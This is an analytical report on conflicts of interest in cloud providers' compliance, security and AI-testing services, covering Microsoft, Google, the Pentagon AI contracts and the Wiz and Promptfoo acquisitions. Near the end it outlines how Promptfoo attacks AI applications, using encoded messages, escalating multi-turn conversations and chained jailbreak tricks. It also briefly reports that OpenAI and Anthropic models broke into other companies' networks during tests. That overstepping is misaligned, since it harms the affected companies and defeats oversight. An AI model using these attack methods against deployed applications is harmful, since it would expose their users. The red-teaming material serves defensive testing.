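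AWS Audit Manager does less. It gathers evidence, such as records of who changed a setting, and sorts it under the requirements of a law or standard. Customers can add evidence from other companies' clouds. AWS tells customers in its user guide that the tool does not assess compliance itself. Without a verdict, the tool has less power to steer them towards a purchase.

AWS closed Audit Manager to new customers on April 30, 2026. It now directs them to "conformance packs", bundles of automatic checks that do produce a score. Audit Manager could present evidence as inconclusive, but AWS says the service behind the packs gives a verdict on everything it records. The packs only cover technical settings, so they cannot check whether a company has written a security policy. For that, AWS recommends outside firms such as Vanta and Drata. One pack covers AI and machine learning, so Amazon already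 decides what its own tool counts as good practice for AI.

### When a higher score means a bigger licence

Suppose a public health agency has a G3 licence, the cheaper of two that Microsoft sells to many US government customers. Compliance Manager recommends that the agency put sensitivity labels on files containing health records, so that the software can restrict who opens them. eGroup's *Improve Your Tenant's Compliance with Purview Compliance Manager*, a walkthrough by an IT contractor, shows a similar action with a "Launch Now" button that opens Microsoft's own labelling tool. Employees can label files by hand under the G3 licence, but software that finds and labels the records automatically requires the more expensive G5 licence or a paid add-on.

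Under Microsoft's rules, labelling by hand would be worth 9 points because it relies on users, and automatic labelling would be worth 27. The G5's retail price is nearly 60% higher than the G3's, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. If the agency pays $1 million a year for G3, upgrading everyone would cost nearly $600,000 more a year and add 18 points. The customer in eGroup's demonstration had 401 points out of 12,308, so 18 more would hardly change its score. But the upgrade would probably help with many other actions on the list, and a salesperson could add up all those points.

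The agency has cheaper choices. It could keep labelling files by hand and train its staff, or buy a rival's labelling software and mark the action as "alternative implemented". Arraya Solutions, another IT contractor, noted in 2022 that an alternative also earns points. The agency might then have to test the rival's software by hand, whereas Compliance Manager can test many Microsoft settings automatically. Microsoft does offer connectors to some other companies' services. The agency could also ask an outside auditor whether its unlabelled files are a serious risk.

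Compliance Manager therefore makes Microsoft's product the easiest option without forcing anyone to buy anything. eGroup's customer had 869 actions to get through, and someone with that many will often choose the easiest option.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In November 2024 ProPublica reported on a much larger sale that began with security advice. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers had stolen data from US agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 licences, which lacked the tools that might have alerted their agencies to the attack. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security was a profit centre. Smith replied that everything Microsoft did, apart from its philanthropy, was designed to generate a return.

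The White House wanted Microsoft to include the advanced security tools in the government's existing licences. Microsoft would not give them away permanently, but in August 2021 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. Under what Microsoft's staff called the White House Offer, agencies could use the G5 security tools free for up to a year, and Microsoft's consultants would install them and train employees on site.

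The consultants may have mattered more than the discount. Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had offered agencies a free year of one G5 tool, Advanced Audit, and fewer accepted than the company had hoped. Installing security software and retraining staff is tedious, so customers put it off, and once they have done it they are reluctant to switch suppliers and repeat the work. Former salespeople told ProPublica they had counted on this reluctance. Three of them said a Microsoft vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would be paying for G5 when the offer ended.

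The salespeople said every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, started paying for G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. Microsoft's staff also expected the upgrades to increase agencies' use of Azure, its cloud platform, which charges for storage and computing power.

Microsoft's salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping competing security products, which they said the G5 had made redundant. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson who now works at the security company Trellix, said that one upgrade could displace half a dozen suppliers or more. Executives at Trellix and another security company, Proofpoint, said they had lost federal contracts. Microsoft's salespeople had a conflict of interest because they were selling one of the competing products, although their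 advice may often have been right, since paying twice for the same protection is wasteful.

Lawyers who spoke to ProPublica questioned whether the offer was legal. Federal agencies must generally hold a competition before buying and may not accept gifts from contractors. They may accept free services if the donor agrees in writing that it will not be paid, and Microsoft signed such agreements for its consultants. It treated the software differently, as a 100% discount on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the upgrades could count as an illegal gift, although he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, said that Microsoft might have shut out competitors by making its product hard to leave before they could bid.

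Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, replied that the government had urgently asked for help and that agencies were free to use other suppliers. He said agencies kept the upgrades because they worked well. Microsoft first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust problems. After Tim Wu, the adviser who had taken the call, denied approving anything, Microsoft described the call as informal. The Defense Department said it had tested several suppliers' products. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said the department chose Microsoft's because it knew they worked.

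The renewals are consistent with both accounts, since customers may renew because they are satisfied or because leaving is too hard. Most of the eight former Microsoft employees who spoke to ProPublica were anonymous, and Sondhi works for a competitor. But they described a plan to make the upgrades hard to remove, and Microsoft defended the forecasts as normal business practice. The lock-in therefore looks at least partly deliberate, even if many agencies would have stayed anyway. In June 2024 Microsoft made a similar offer to rural hospitals, which included a free year of the private-sector version of G5.

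### Logs that cost extra

A breach in 2023 tested the value of the more expensive licence. Hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that lets its holder create digital passes to users' accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in 2021.

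The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. At the time, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key they used.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the breach. The department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log that recorded each time someone opened a mailbox. The department could see this log only because it paid for G5, which few, if any, of the other victims did.

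The other victims also had trouble finding out what the hackers had taken. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the Commerce Department after the breach, but it had not collected the earlier data. It first told the department that the hackers had got in on June 21, but later logs indicated June 6. British investigators could not properly check Microsoft's account either, because the British victims did not have the premium logs. Customers who had not paid extra for these logs had to rely on Microsoft for information about its own failure.

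The Cyber Safety Review Board acknowledged that buying the log would not have been enough. Few organisations analysed it in detail, and the State Department's staff drew on three years of experience when they wrote their alerts. The premium product did work for a customer that used it well, but Microsoft charged extra for the means of noticing a failure in its own email service.

Compliance Manager would have given customers little reason to buy the log. Auditing who has access to a system is a detective action, worth at most 3 points. A strict password policy could be worth 27 but would have been useless against hackers who could forge authentication tokens, so a customer could have scored high and still missed the breach.

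Microsoft changed its policy eight days after it disclosed the breach. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled the default storage period to 180 days. In February 2024 Microsoft began giving the expanded logs to all federal civilian agencies, whatever their licence, according to SC Media.

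Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* reported that customers still have to pay for a premium plan to get longer storage, extra analysis and faster access to the log data. Directions on Microsoft (2023), an analyst firm, pointed out that Microsoft had not made all log data free for all business customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that every cloud provider log all access to customers' business data, including access by the provider itself, and give customers the logs for free.

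FedRAMP, a government programme, is supposed to check cloud providers' security claims so that agencies don't have to take the providers' word. Former employees told ProPublica that it now does little more than approve what the industry submits. The agency that runs FedRAMP disputes this and says it has strengthened oversight.

### Testing and filtering tools for AI applications

Cloud providers now sell similar help, including filters and testing tools, to customers who build AI applications. A filter checks each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. A testing tool grades the application's answers, which it gets by sending the application many questions or attacks or by taking answers the customer has already collected.

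| Provider | Filter | Testing tool | Does it work on models hosted elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure AI Content Safety | AI Red Teaming Agent | The filter does. The testing tool does when customers run it themselves, but at launch the version in Microsoft's cloud tested only models hosted there |
| Amazon | Bedrock Guardrails | Bedrock Evaluations | Both do, but for tests the customer must collect the outside model's answers |
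| Google | Model Armor | Gen AI evaluation service | Both do |

Microsoft's filter rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and checks for attempts to override the application's instructions. Its testing tool builds on PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming software, and reports the share of attacks that succeed. Amazon's filter can also block topics that the customer chooses, such as investment advice, and flag answers that the source documents do not support. Google sells a filter that checks for harmful content, leaks of sensitive data and dangerous links. It has also bought the security company Wiz.

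Because these tools work on outside models, they lock customers in less than the G5 upgrades did, but staying with one provider is still easier. Suppose a bank runs its customer-service assistant on a model in Microsoft's cloud and wants to move to a model in Amazon's. It could keep Microsoft's filter, but it would then have to send every customer's question to both companies, which adds cost, delay and a privacy risk. It would more likely switch to Amazon's filter. The two companies rate harmful content on different scales, so the bank would have to choose new thresholds and repeat its tests for each assistant, which is a moderate amount of work for one assistant but a lot for fifty.

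Grading raises a separate problem because all three testing tools can use AI models as judges, and Google's service uses Gemini by default. Under that default, a customer who compares Gemini with a rival's model would be using Gemini to score both. Gemini may also miss faults in its own answers that it missed when writing them, a problem of correlated misses that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe. Customers can reduce this risk by comparing some of the judge's scores with human reviewers' scores.

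### The state of competition inquiries

The most advanced inquiry is the investigation of Microsoft by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also proposed separating the Big Four's audit practices from their other business. The CMA began the case in May 2026 and in October proposed designating Microsoft as having strategic market status, a legal label for very powerful technology companies that lets the regulator impose special rules on them. The consultation on the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed, and the deadline for a final decision is February 13, 2027, according to its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026).

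The proposal covers security software as well as Windows, office programs, server software and databases. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA attributed Microsoft's strength partly to the barriers customers face when switching. The regulator also plans to look at how Microsoft bundles its software and whether customers can freely choose other companies' AI tools. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (2026), an industry group, told the CMA that Microsoft's market power in business software was "unparalleled" and its position entrenched.

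It is less clear whether the case will affect compliance scores. The law firm Macfarlanes lists Entra, Active Directory, Intune and Defender as the security products under investigation. These control logins, manage devices and block attacks. Purview, the product family that includes Compliance Manager, is not on the list, although the CMA could treat it as part of the office software. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reported that the CMA's plans include security software and AI features only as subjects for possible further work.

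The CMA has been less strict with the cloud platforms themselves. In March 2026 it decided not to open similar cases into Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud infrastructure, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called a surprise. Both companies had announced changes to give British customers more choice. According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the regulator thought by October that more could be done, and in November it asked cloud developers for evidence about the systems that control who can log in to what.

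The US Federal Trade Commission gathered public comments on cloud providers in 2023. ProPublica noted that a coalition backed by Google and Amazon used the process to complain about Microsoft. Press reports in November 2024 described a wider commission investigation into Microsoft's cloud, security and AI businesses.

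## Developers paid to advise on ethics and risk: Google Cloud and the Pentagon contracts

Cloud providers' compliance tools mostly check settings or count how often an attack succeeds. Advice on ethics and risk is harder to check, because it depends on judging what might go wrong and how much it would matter. A developer that gives such advice usually hopes to sell the same customer more AI. Google Cloud planned to offer ethics advice to businesses in 2020, and in 2025 four developers agreed to advise the US Defense Department on risk.

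### Google's plan for ethics advice

In August 2020 Wired reported that Google might start advising other companies on AI ethics before the end of the year. The Next Web's *Google says it's going to sell ethics advice to AI companies* (2020), which relayed the story, said Google would begin with tasks such as spotting racial bias in image-recognition software and writing guidelines for AI projects. Later it might charge for its advice and audit customers' AI systems, for example by checking whether a bank's lending algorithm was biased against minority applicants. IEEE's *How Can Organizations Ensure Their AI Systems Are Ethical?* reported that Google had not yet decided whether some of the services would be free.

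Tracy Frey, a director of AI strategy in Google's cloud division, spoke for the plan and told Wired that Google had already advised some clients and that others had asked for help, according to Biometric Update's *AI regrets, Google has had a few*. Frey also said that Google did not want to "sound like the moral police".

A few days later, Frey made the business case for careful review in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020), citing a survey in which more than 90% of executives said they had met ethical problems when adopting AI. Of those, 40% had abandoned the project. On those figures, about 36 of every 100 companies gave up on a project at least partly for ethical reasons. Google might have sold computing power or software for any of those projects, so if good advice could fix the problem, Google would gain a sale as well as giving the customer a system it could use.

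This argument works only for projects that can be fixed. Some of those 36 companies were probably right to give up, and Google would have earned more by persuading them to continue. The argument also leaves out the people the system is used to judge. If a bank's algorithm unfairly refuses loans to one ethnic group, the bank would like to hear that the algorithm is acceptable, and Google would like the bank to keep running it. The rejected applicants do not choose the auditor and may never see its report.

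IEEE quoted a related objection from Brian Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. Green said Google was legally compelled to make money. He accepted that this can be compatible with ethics, but thought it might make some decisions less ethical.

Other critics doubted the customers' motives. The Next Web argued that businesses mainly want someone to blame if they are caught using a biased algorithm, and Biometric Update suggested that Google's advice could give some customers a "legal fig leaf". A customer who wants that protection has no reason to look for a strict adviser, just as the factories in Gujarat had no reason to look for a strict auditor.

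Google could reply that it had turned down business on ethical grounds. In 2019 a Google Cloud review committee decided against a product for judging people's creditworthiness because it might discriminate by race or gender, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). A second committee, four senior executives who all had to agree, then rejected many proposals to build custom credit systems for clients. In 2020 Google Cloud paused all such work.

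These credit decisions are only weak evidence of how strict Google would have been as an auditor. They probably cost Google money, and they suggest that its staff could recognise a serious problem in lending, the field used as an example of a possible audit. But the committees were deciding what Google itself would build, and Google would have taken much of the blame for a biased product. In a paid audit, the client would take more of the blame, and Google might lose the client by objecting.

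### What Google sold instead

Google does not appear to have launched the paid ethics audits. Its public progress reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022 describe training, free tools and reviews of Google's own products and deals, but no paid audits of customers' AI.

According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), the company went ahead with the training, running workshops for seven cloud clients in healthcare, banking and education. It also planned to offer the same training free to its partners, the companies that help customers install and use its cloud products. In 2022, Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* reported that partners seeking its machine-learning specialisation now had to meet responsible-AI requirements, including a new course. The free two-hour course presents Google's own practices as a framework for others, according to Google Cloud's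 *Responsible AI*. The requirement gives Google a little power to set standards, because partners who learn its method may pass it on to their customers.

The audits depend on judgements about ethical principles, which, according to Frey's own article, are often subjective and impossible to measure. Frey also wrote that no checklist can sort acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones. An honest auditor could still give a useful opinion, but the client would struggle to tell a careful opinion from a convenient one. As with red-teaming, a second opinion would not settle the question.

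Google has asked outsiders to examine its own work. Before it released a tool that recognises celebrities' faces, it commissioned BSR, a non-profit, to assess the tool's effects on human rights. BSR warned that customers might misuse the tool for surveillance, and Google adopted BSR's recommendations, which included limiting the tool to vetted customers and letting celebrities opt out. *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, by Manfra and Godfrey, reports that Google also invited Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, to examine how it governs AI. Google chose both reviewers, so neither was fully independent, but neither was selling Google an AI model.

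Mandiant's consulting is the current Google service closest to the planned audits. According to Google Cloud's *Mandiant AI Security Consulting Solutions*, Mandiant's security assessments use NIST's framework as well as Google's own, so Google alone does not decide what counts as secure. But the service focuses on attacks and weak safeguards, and its description does not mention bias. A bank that bought it might learn that its lending algorithm was hard to hack without learning whether it was fair.

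Google Cloud's main consulting arm helps customers build AI applications. According to Moore, in *Unlock the business impact of gen AI*, its Generative AI Ops service helps customers choose a model, design tests for the application, tune it in response to the results, and monitor it for errors once it is running. Combining these tasks is efficient, but it creates a self-review problem, because a consultant who recommended Gemini and then designed the test would have a reason to pick questions that Gemini answers well. The customer could guard against this by writing some of the questions itself and setting the pass mark before seeing any results.

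Much of the consulting leads customers to Google's other products. *New services to help enterprises adopt AI from Google Cloud Consulting* (Moore, 2025) describes three packages that Google Cloud launched in April 2025. One connects a company's data to a search tool that uses Gemini, one moves its AI work onto Google's chips, and one runs Oracle's databases on Google's cloud. The chip package lets customers switch back to other chips, which reduces lock-in. Moore also reported that projects to install Google's AI had become the fastest-growing part of the consulting business.

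Google Cloud's *Automate with GenAI* lists another package at $25,000, for which Google's staff build a prototype in two weeks that demonstrates Google's own AI products. A large customer might later spend many times that amount on the models and computing power. Google can therefore use cheap consulting to win sales of a much more expensive product, whereas auditors sold consulting to clients already paying for an audit.

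Google also pays other firms to bring in this business. In 2026 it announced a $750 million fund for partners who build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its funding for partners covers trials of Gemini, incentives for customers to use more of Google's services, and security assessments by Wiz, which Google owns, according to CRN's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026). Google could therefore pay the same partner to check a customer's security and to increase that customer's use of Gemini.

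None of this is hidden, and a company that hires Google's consultants to install Gemini knows that Google makes it. The conflict of interest matters more if the company also asks the consultants whether to use AI at all.

### The advisory clauses in the Pentagon contracts

On July 14, 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, although the department would pay only for what it ordered. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses such as logistics, intelligence and combat.

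The companies also agreed to give advice. The details became public in September 2026 with The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Intercept had sued the government and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. They describe four kinds of advice:

- Risk forecasting and threat exercises: the companies predict what dangers the next AI models might bring and think up ways in which things could go wrong.
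- Tabletop exercises: the companies' engineers and policy experts act out invented crises with the department's staff.
- Seminars and briefings: the companies teach the department's staff what AI models can do, and Google leads several seminars on using AI responsibly.
- Feedback on strategy: the companies comment on the department's plans for adopting frontier AI.

The strategy feedback was meant to ensure that AI could be "delivered and scaled" to meet the armed forces' needs. Feedback with that purpose lets the companies advise on how the department should use more AI, but not on whether it should.

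The department could also share information with the companies, including briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, its plans for adopting AI, and datasets for testing AI on military tasks. The companies need some of this information to give useful advice. A supplier that knows a customer's plans also has an advantage over competitors that don't, although here four rivals had similar access.

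According to the contracts, the department needed the companies' forecasts "to avoid strategic surprise", because developers know what is coming next. If a developer were testing an unreleased model that could break into computer networks without human help, the department would want to know before an enemy had something similar. No outside assessor could warn it without access to the model. When Anthropic announced its contract, it advertised its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" and said it would help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

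This is a good reason to ask developers what their models can do, but a weaker reason to rely on them to judge how serious a danger is or what the department should do about it. Those questions depend on military and political judgement, where developers have no special advantage.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. She told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. In her view, developers' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and emphasised risks that suit the developers, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned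 whether such companies were fit to help design safeguards. She would prefer the government to rely on independent assessments.

The incentive she describes is real. Suppose a developer has two warnings for the department. One is that an enemy will soon have AI that can attack military networks, which is a reason to buy AI defences. The other is that officers will trust AI summaries of intelligence reports too much, which is a reason to buy less AI or introduce it more slowly. Both may be true, but only the first helps the developer's sales. A forecast that is mostly about the first warning can therefore be misleading even if everything in it is true.

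The break-ins support Khlaaf's argument less clearly. They are a reason to doubt the companies' control over their models, but they also show that some alarming warnings about AI are more than speculation. The companies also disclosed the break-ins themselves, although they may have had little choice because other companies were affected.

Khlaaf also called it a "subversion of democratic processes" when developers take over decisions about life-or-death risks. The contracts require the companies to supply forecasts and feedback but leave the decisions to the department, which can ignore both. The Intercept did not report the content of any forecast, so its documents cannot show whether the advice was skewed or whether officials followed it.

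### What each buyer can check

A bank that paid Google to audit its lending algorithm could check much of the result against its own lending records. Suppose the bank received 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups with similar incomes and debts, and refused 200 people in one group and 300 in the other. It would have a reason to investigate even if Google's report was favourable. It could also give the same records to another auditor.

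The Defense Department would find it harder to check a forecast about a model that only the developer can use. But it could still track each company's accuracy. For example, it could ask each company to predict how often its next model will make serious errors in summarising intelligence reports, then test the model when it arrives. After a few rounds, the department would know whose forecasts to trust. This would work poorly for rare disasters, because a company could be wrong about them for years before anyone found out.

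It is unclear how much testing the department does. In 2025 it would not say whether it had vetted the four companies' models before signing the contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official said only that the department would assess opportunities and risks as it built the prototypes. Khlaaf noted that the department had recently halved the size of the office that oversees its operational testing.

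Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the government could do much more with the weights than with ordinary access. He thought the Pentagon needed both the companies' test results and the ability to run its own tests. Even without the weights, the Pentagon can try a model on its own tasks and count the errors.

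The contracts may have made those tests less reliable, because they let the department share some of its test datasets with the companies. A model trained on the questions could score well without being better at the work. The Intercept did not report that any company had trained a model on those datasets, and the department could avoid the problem by keeping some questions secret.

Hiring four competing companies gives the department another safeguard. If OpenAI played down a weakness in its model, Google would have a reason to point it out. This competition helps the department choose between models, but it helps less with deciding how much AI to buy, because all four companies gain if the department buys more.

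### Whether the advice led to sales

Google reported in 2020 that its workshops had led to "technology pilots", or trial projects. The tools it shared there were free, and it did not say whether any of the seven clients later bought more from Google.

The Defense Department later bought more from its advisers. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions. In February 2026 OpenAI signed an amendment that let the department use its models on classified networks, and Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements. Earlier drafts had called for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, but OpenAI and the department said the final contract had no such term.

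The advice may have encouraged these deals, but nothing in the documents shows that it did. The original contracts were for prototypes, and a customer that likes a prototype will often buy the finished product whether or not the supplier comments on the customer's strategy. To show that the advice mattered, someone would need to compare the department's plans before and after the companies commented on them, and those comments are not public.

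OpenAI's amendment also allows its engineers to work inside military commands and help staff use its models. This could create more lock-in than the seminars or forecasts, much as Microsoft's consultants made its security tools harder to replace after its 2021 offer to federal agencies. The amendment also has a section on oversight of the system, but the government redacted all of it.

Anthropic's dispute with the department is evidence that advisers did not control the department. Anthropic signed the same kind of advisory terms in 2025. It then refused to let the department use its models on classified networks unless the contract banned their use for domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The department turned to Anthropic's rivals, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and banned the government from using its services. A federal judge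 overturned that decision in August.

Even so, the department could not drop Anthropic's models immediately. During the dispute, Anthropic promised that if the department decided to leave, the company would help it switch providers without disrupting military operations. The US military reportedly kept using Anthropic's models to choose targets in Iran after Hegseth's ban. This suggests some lock-in, but the lock-in came from building the models into military work and would probably have arisen even if Anthropic had never advised the department.

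## Independent testing tools bought by a company they test: Wiz and Promptfoo

A company that picks an independent testing tool cannot know who will own it later. OpenAI announced on March 9, 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. Two days later, Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, whose software looks for security holes in cloud systems. Each tool tests its buyer's products as well as those of the buyer's rivals.

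### What Wiz can see

Many large companies rent computers from several cloud providers. A retailer might run its website on Amazon's cloud, its office systems on Microsoft's and its sales analysis on Google's. Each provider sells security tools, but the retailer's staff would rather look at one list of problems than three.

Wiz builds that list in two steps. Its software first collects the settings of a customer's cloud services, as Google Cloud explains in a guide to running Wiz on its platform. The settings might show, for example, that anyone on the internet can reach a customer database. Wiz then looks inside the rented machines. According to Wiz's *Agentless Scanning Best Practices*, scanners of this kind make a temporary encrypted copy of a machine's disk and search the copy for known flaws, malicious software and exposed passwords while the machine keeps running. They then delete the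 copy, usually within minutes or hours.

Wiz also ranks the problems it finds, and staff who face thousands of warnings will start with the highest-ranked ones. Wiz can see which clouds a customer uses, what runs on each, and where each is weak. According to Google (2026), half of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use Wiz. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all want those companies' business.

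### The European Commission's review

The deal fell below the revenue thresholds for an automatic EU merger review. Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden could still have reviewed it separately, so Google asked the European Commission to review it instead. The Commission approved the deal on February 10, 2026, five weeks after Google's formal notification, without opening an in-depth investigation.

The European Commission's *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* (2026) sets out two theories of harm, meaning ways the merger might damage competition. The first is that Google might use Wiz to pull customers towards its own cloud, by bundling Wiz with other Google products or making it stop working on other clouds. The Commission found that customers could switch to several credible competitors if Google tried this. It also noted that Google trails Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure.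 A retailer with most of its machines on Amazon's cloud, for example, would have little use for a version of Wiz that didn't work there.

The second theory was that Google would get commercially sensitive data about rival cloud providers. The Commission found that the data was not commercially sensitive and that other security software companies could generally get it too.

Because the approval was unconditional, Google made no binding promises. When it completed the purchase, it said publicly that Wiz would keep working on all major clouds, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Nobody can fine Google under the merger decision for breaking that promise, but Google has a good reason to keep it because it would otherwise lose customers.

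Critics thought the Commission had cleared the deal too quickly. *Surely Not Again!* (2026), by CISPE, a trade group of European cloud providers, warned that Google could write Wiz's licence terms to tie customers to its cloud, and could learn how they used other clouds in order to win them over. CISPE's members compete with Google and have an interest in the outcome. Five civil-society groups made a similar complaint, according to the Open Markets Institute's *European Civil Society Organisations Condemn Clearance of Google's Acquisition of Wiz*. Their statement, which appears in SOMO's *EU sides with Big Tech*, argued that customers valued Wiz because it was neutral between clouds, and that a short review based on market shares and prices could not address the loss of that neutrality.

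On data, the Commission asked whether Google would learn secrets about Amazon or Microsoft, while CISPE also worried about what Google would learn about those companies' customers. Suppose Wiz shows that a retailer runs 400 machines on Amazon's cloud and that half of them use outdated software. Amazon might not consider this a trade secret, but a Google salesperson could use it when pitching to the retailer. The Commission pointed out that other security companies can see the same information, but most of them have no cloud to sell. A customer could ask for a contract that forbids Wiz from sharing such details with Google's sales staff.

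The Commission did not discuss in its announcement whether Wiz would still report its findings honestly. Suppose Wiz started to rate an exposed database as "critical" on Amazon's cloud and only "high" on Google's. Wiz's product would still work on every cloud, and no data would leak, but Amazon's cloud would look less safe than it was. There is no public evidence that Wiz does this. A customer could check for it without seeing Wiz's code by making the same harmless mistakes on each cloud and comparing the ratings. The comparison would be rough, since the clouds have different default protections and the same mistake can be more dangerous on one than on another.

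The Commission relied on customers' ability to leave, which protects them well against harms they would notice, such as Wiz dropping support for Amazon. It protects them much less against a small bias in the ratings, because customers who don't know about the bias have no reason to leave.

### How Promptfoo attacks an application

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Outsiders can check more of Promptfoo's software for bias than Wiz's, because much of Promptfoo's code is public, while Wiz keeps its software on its own servers.

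Suppose a bank wants to test its customer-service assistant. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the bank first describes what the assistant is for, who uses it and what it must not reveal. The tool then works in four stages:

- Plugins write the attacks. Each plugin covers one kind of failure, such as leaking information from another customer's conversation or agreeing to a contract without permission. An AI model writes the attack messages, five per plugin unless the bank asks for more.
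- Strategies change how the attacks arrive. One hides the message in Morse code, and another starts with innocent questions and becomes more harmful over a long conversation.
- The tool sends the attacks to the assistant and records its answers.
- An AI model grades each answer against the bank's description. An answer passes or fails, and also gets a score from 0, a complete violation, to 1.

If the bank chose 20 plugins, it would get 100 attacks, plus the variations that the strategies add. It would then get a report that sorts the failures by severity.

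Promptfoo can test applications that run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, models hosted in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and models that a company runs on its own computers, according to Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions*. It can also run the same test on several models and show the results side by side. The project's public page lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users, so OpenAI was buying a tool that one of its main rivals had used.

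Reports of how many people use Promptfoo differ because they count different things. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used it, that 130,000 were active each month, and that teams at more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. OpenAI (2026) gave only the Fortune 500 figure, which can include a company where only one team uses Promptfoo. Socket's package-tracking page, *promptfoo*, showed 228,000 downloads in a week. Automatic systems often download a package each time they run a test, so the number of people was probably much lower. In November 2026 Cankurt, in *Promptfoo*, counted 26,890 stars on GitHub, which hosts the code, but a star takes one click to give and shows interest more than use.

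### What OpenAI planned and promised

OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for making and running "AI coworkers", agents that do office work. Frontier would automatically test customers' agents by attacking them, and show developers the results while they were still writing the software. It would also keep records of the tests for managers and regulators.

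Those records could create lock-in, because a customer that switched platforms might have to leave its test history behind. The open-source tool can export results as spreadsheet files, so a company that also tests with that version can keep its own copy of those results.

OpenAI also promised to "continue building the open-source project". It did not mention rivals' models in its announcement, but the founders said Promptfoo would keep supporting a diverse range of companies and models. Neither statement specified how long the support would last. According to a notice on the project's page dated March 16, Promptfoo had joined OpenAI and would keep its existing open licence.

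OpenAI has since introduced a related managed service for businesses called OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes the service and recommends Promptfoo to those who want an open-source tool. Customers need OpenAI's written permission to use the service to look for flaws in anyone else's code. This rule makes it harder for criminals to prepare a break-in with the service, but it also gives OpenAI a say in who may use it to examine a competitor's software.

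OpenAI now benefits when applications built on its own models look safe and when those built on Claude or Gemini look unsafe. Readers can check four places for signs that these incentives have affected Promptfoo.

### The choice of attacks

Even if every attack in a test is fair, whoever chooses the mix of attacks can choose which model does better, because models have different weaknesses. Suppose, using invented figures, that model A fails 10% of coded attacks and 30% of attacks spread over long conversations, while model B fails 30% and 10%. In a test with 80 coded attacks and 20 long conversations, A fails 14 times and B fails 26 times. With 20 coded attacks and 80 long conversations, the results are reversed.

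Promptfoo's public code repository keeps past versions, so an outsider can read the names of all the tool's plugins and strategies, see which ones it uses by default, and compare today's list with the list from before March 2026. But they can't see how the tool writes many of the attacks, because that happens on Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the attacks that work only this way, which include the tests for harmful content and bias, the medical and financial tests, and several tests for hacking.

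The servers also run two of Promptfoo's three default strategies, "composite" and "meta", which try to get past the model's safeguards. Composite chains several known tricks together, while meta learns from failed attempts. The third default strategy sends the original attacks unchanged. Because composite and meta run only on the servers, the public code doesn't show how the tool produces its more sophisticated default attacks.

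An outside researcher could still check for a slant by building two copies of the same assistant, one on an OpenAI model and one on Claude, giving Promptfoo the same description of both, and saving the attacks to compare. If the Claude copy consistently got harder attacks, that could suggest a slant. The meta strategy would complicate the comparison because it is supposed to choose different attacks for different targets.

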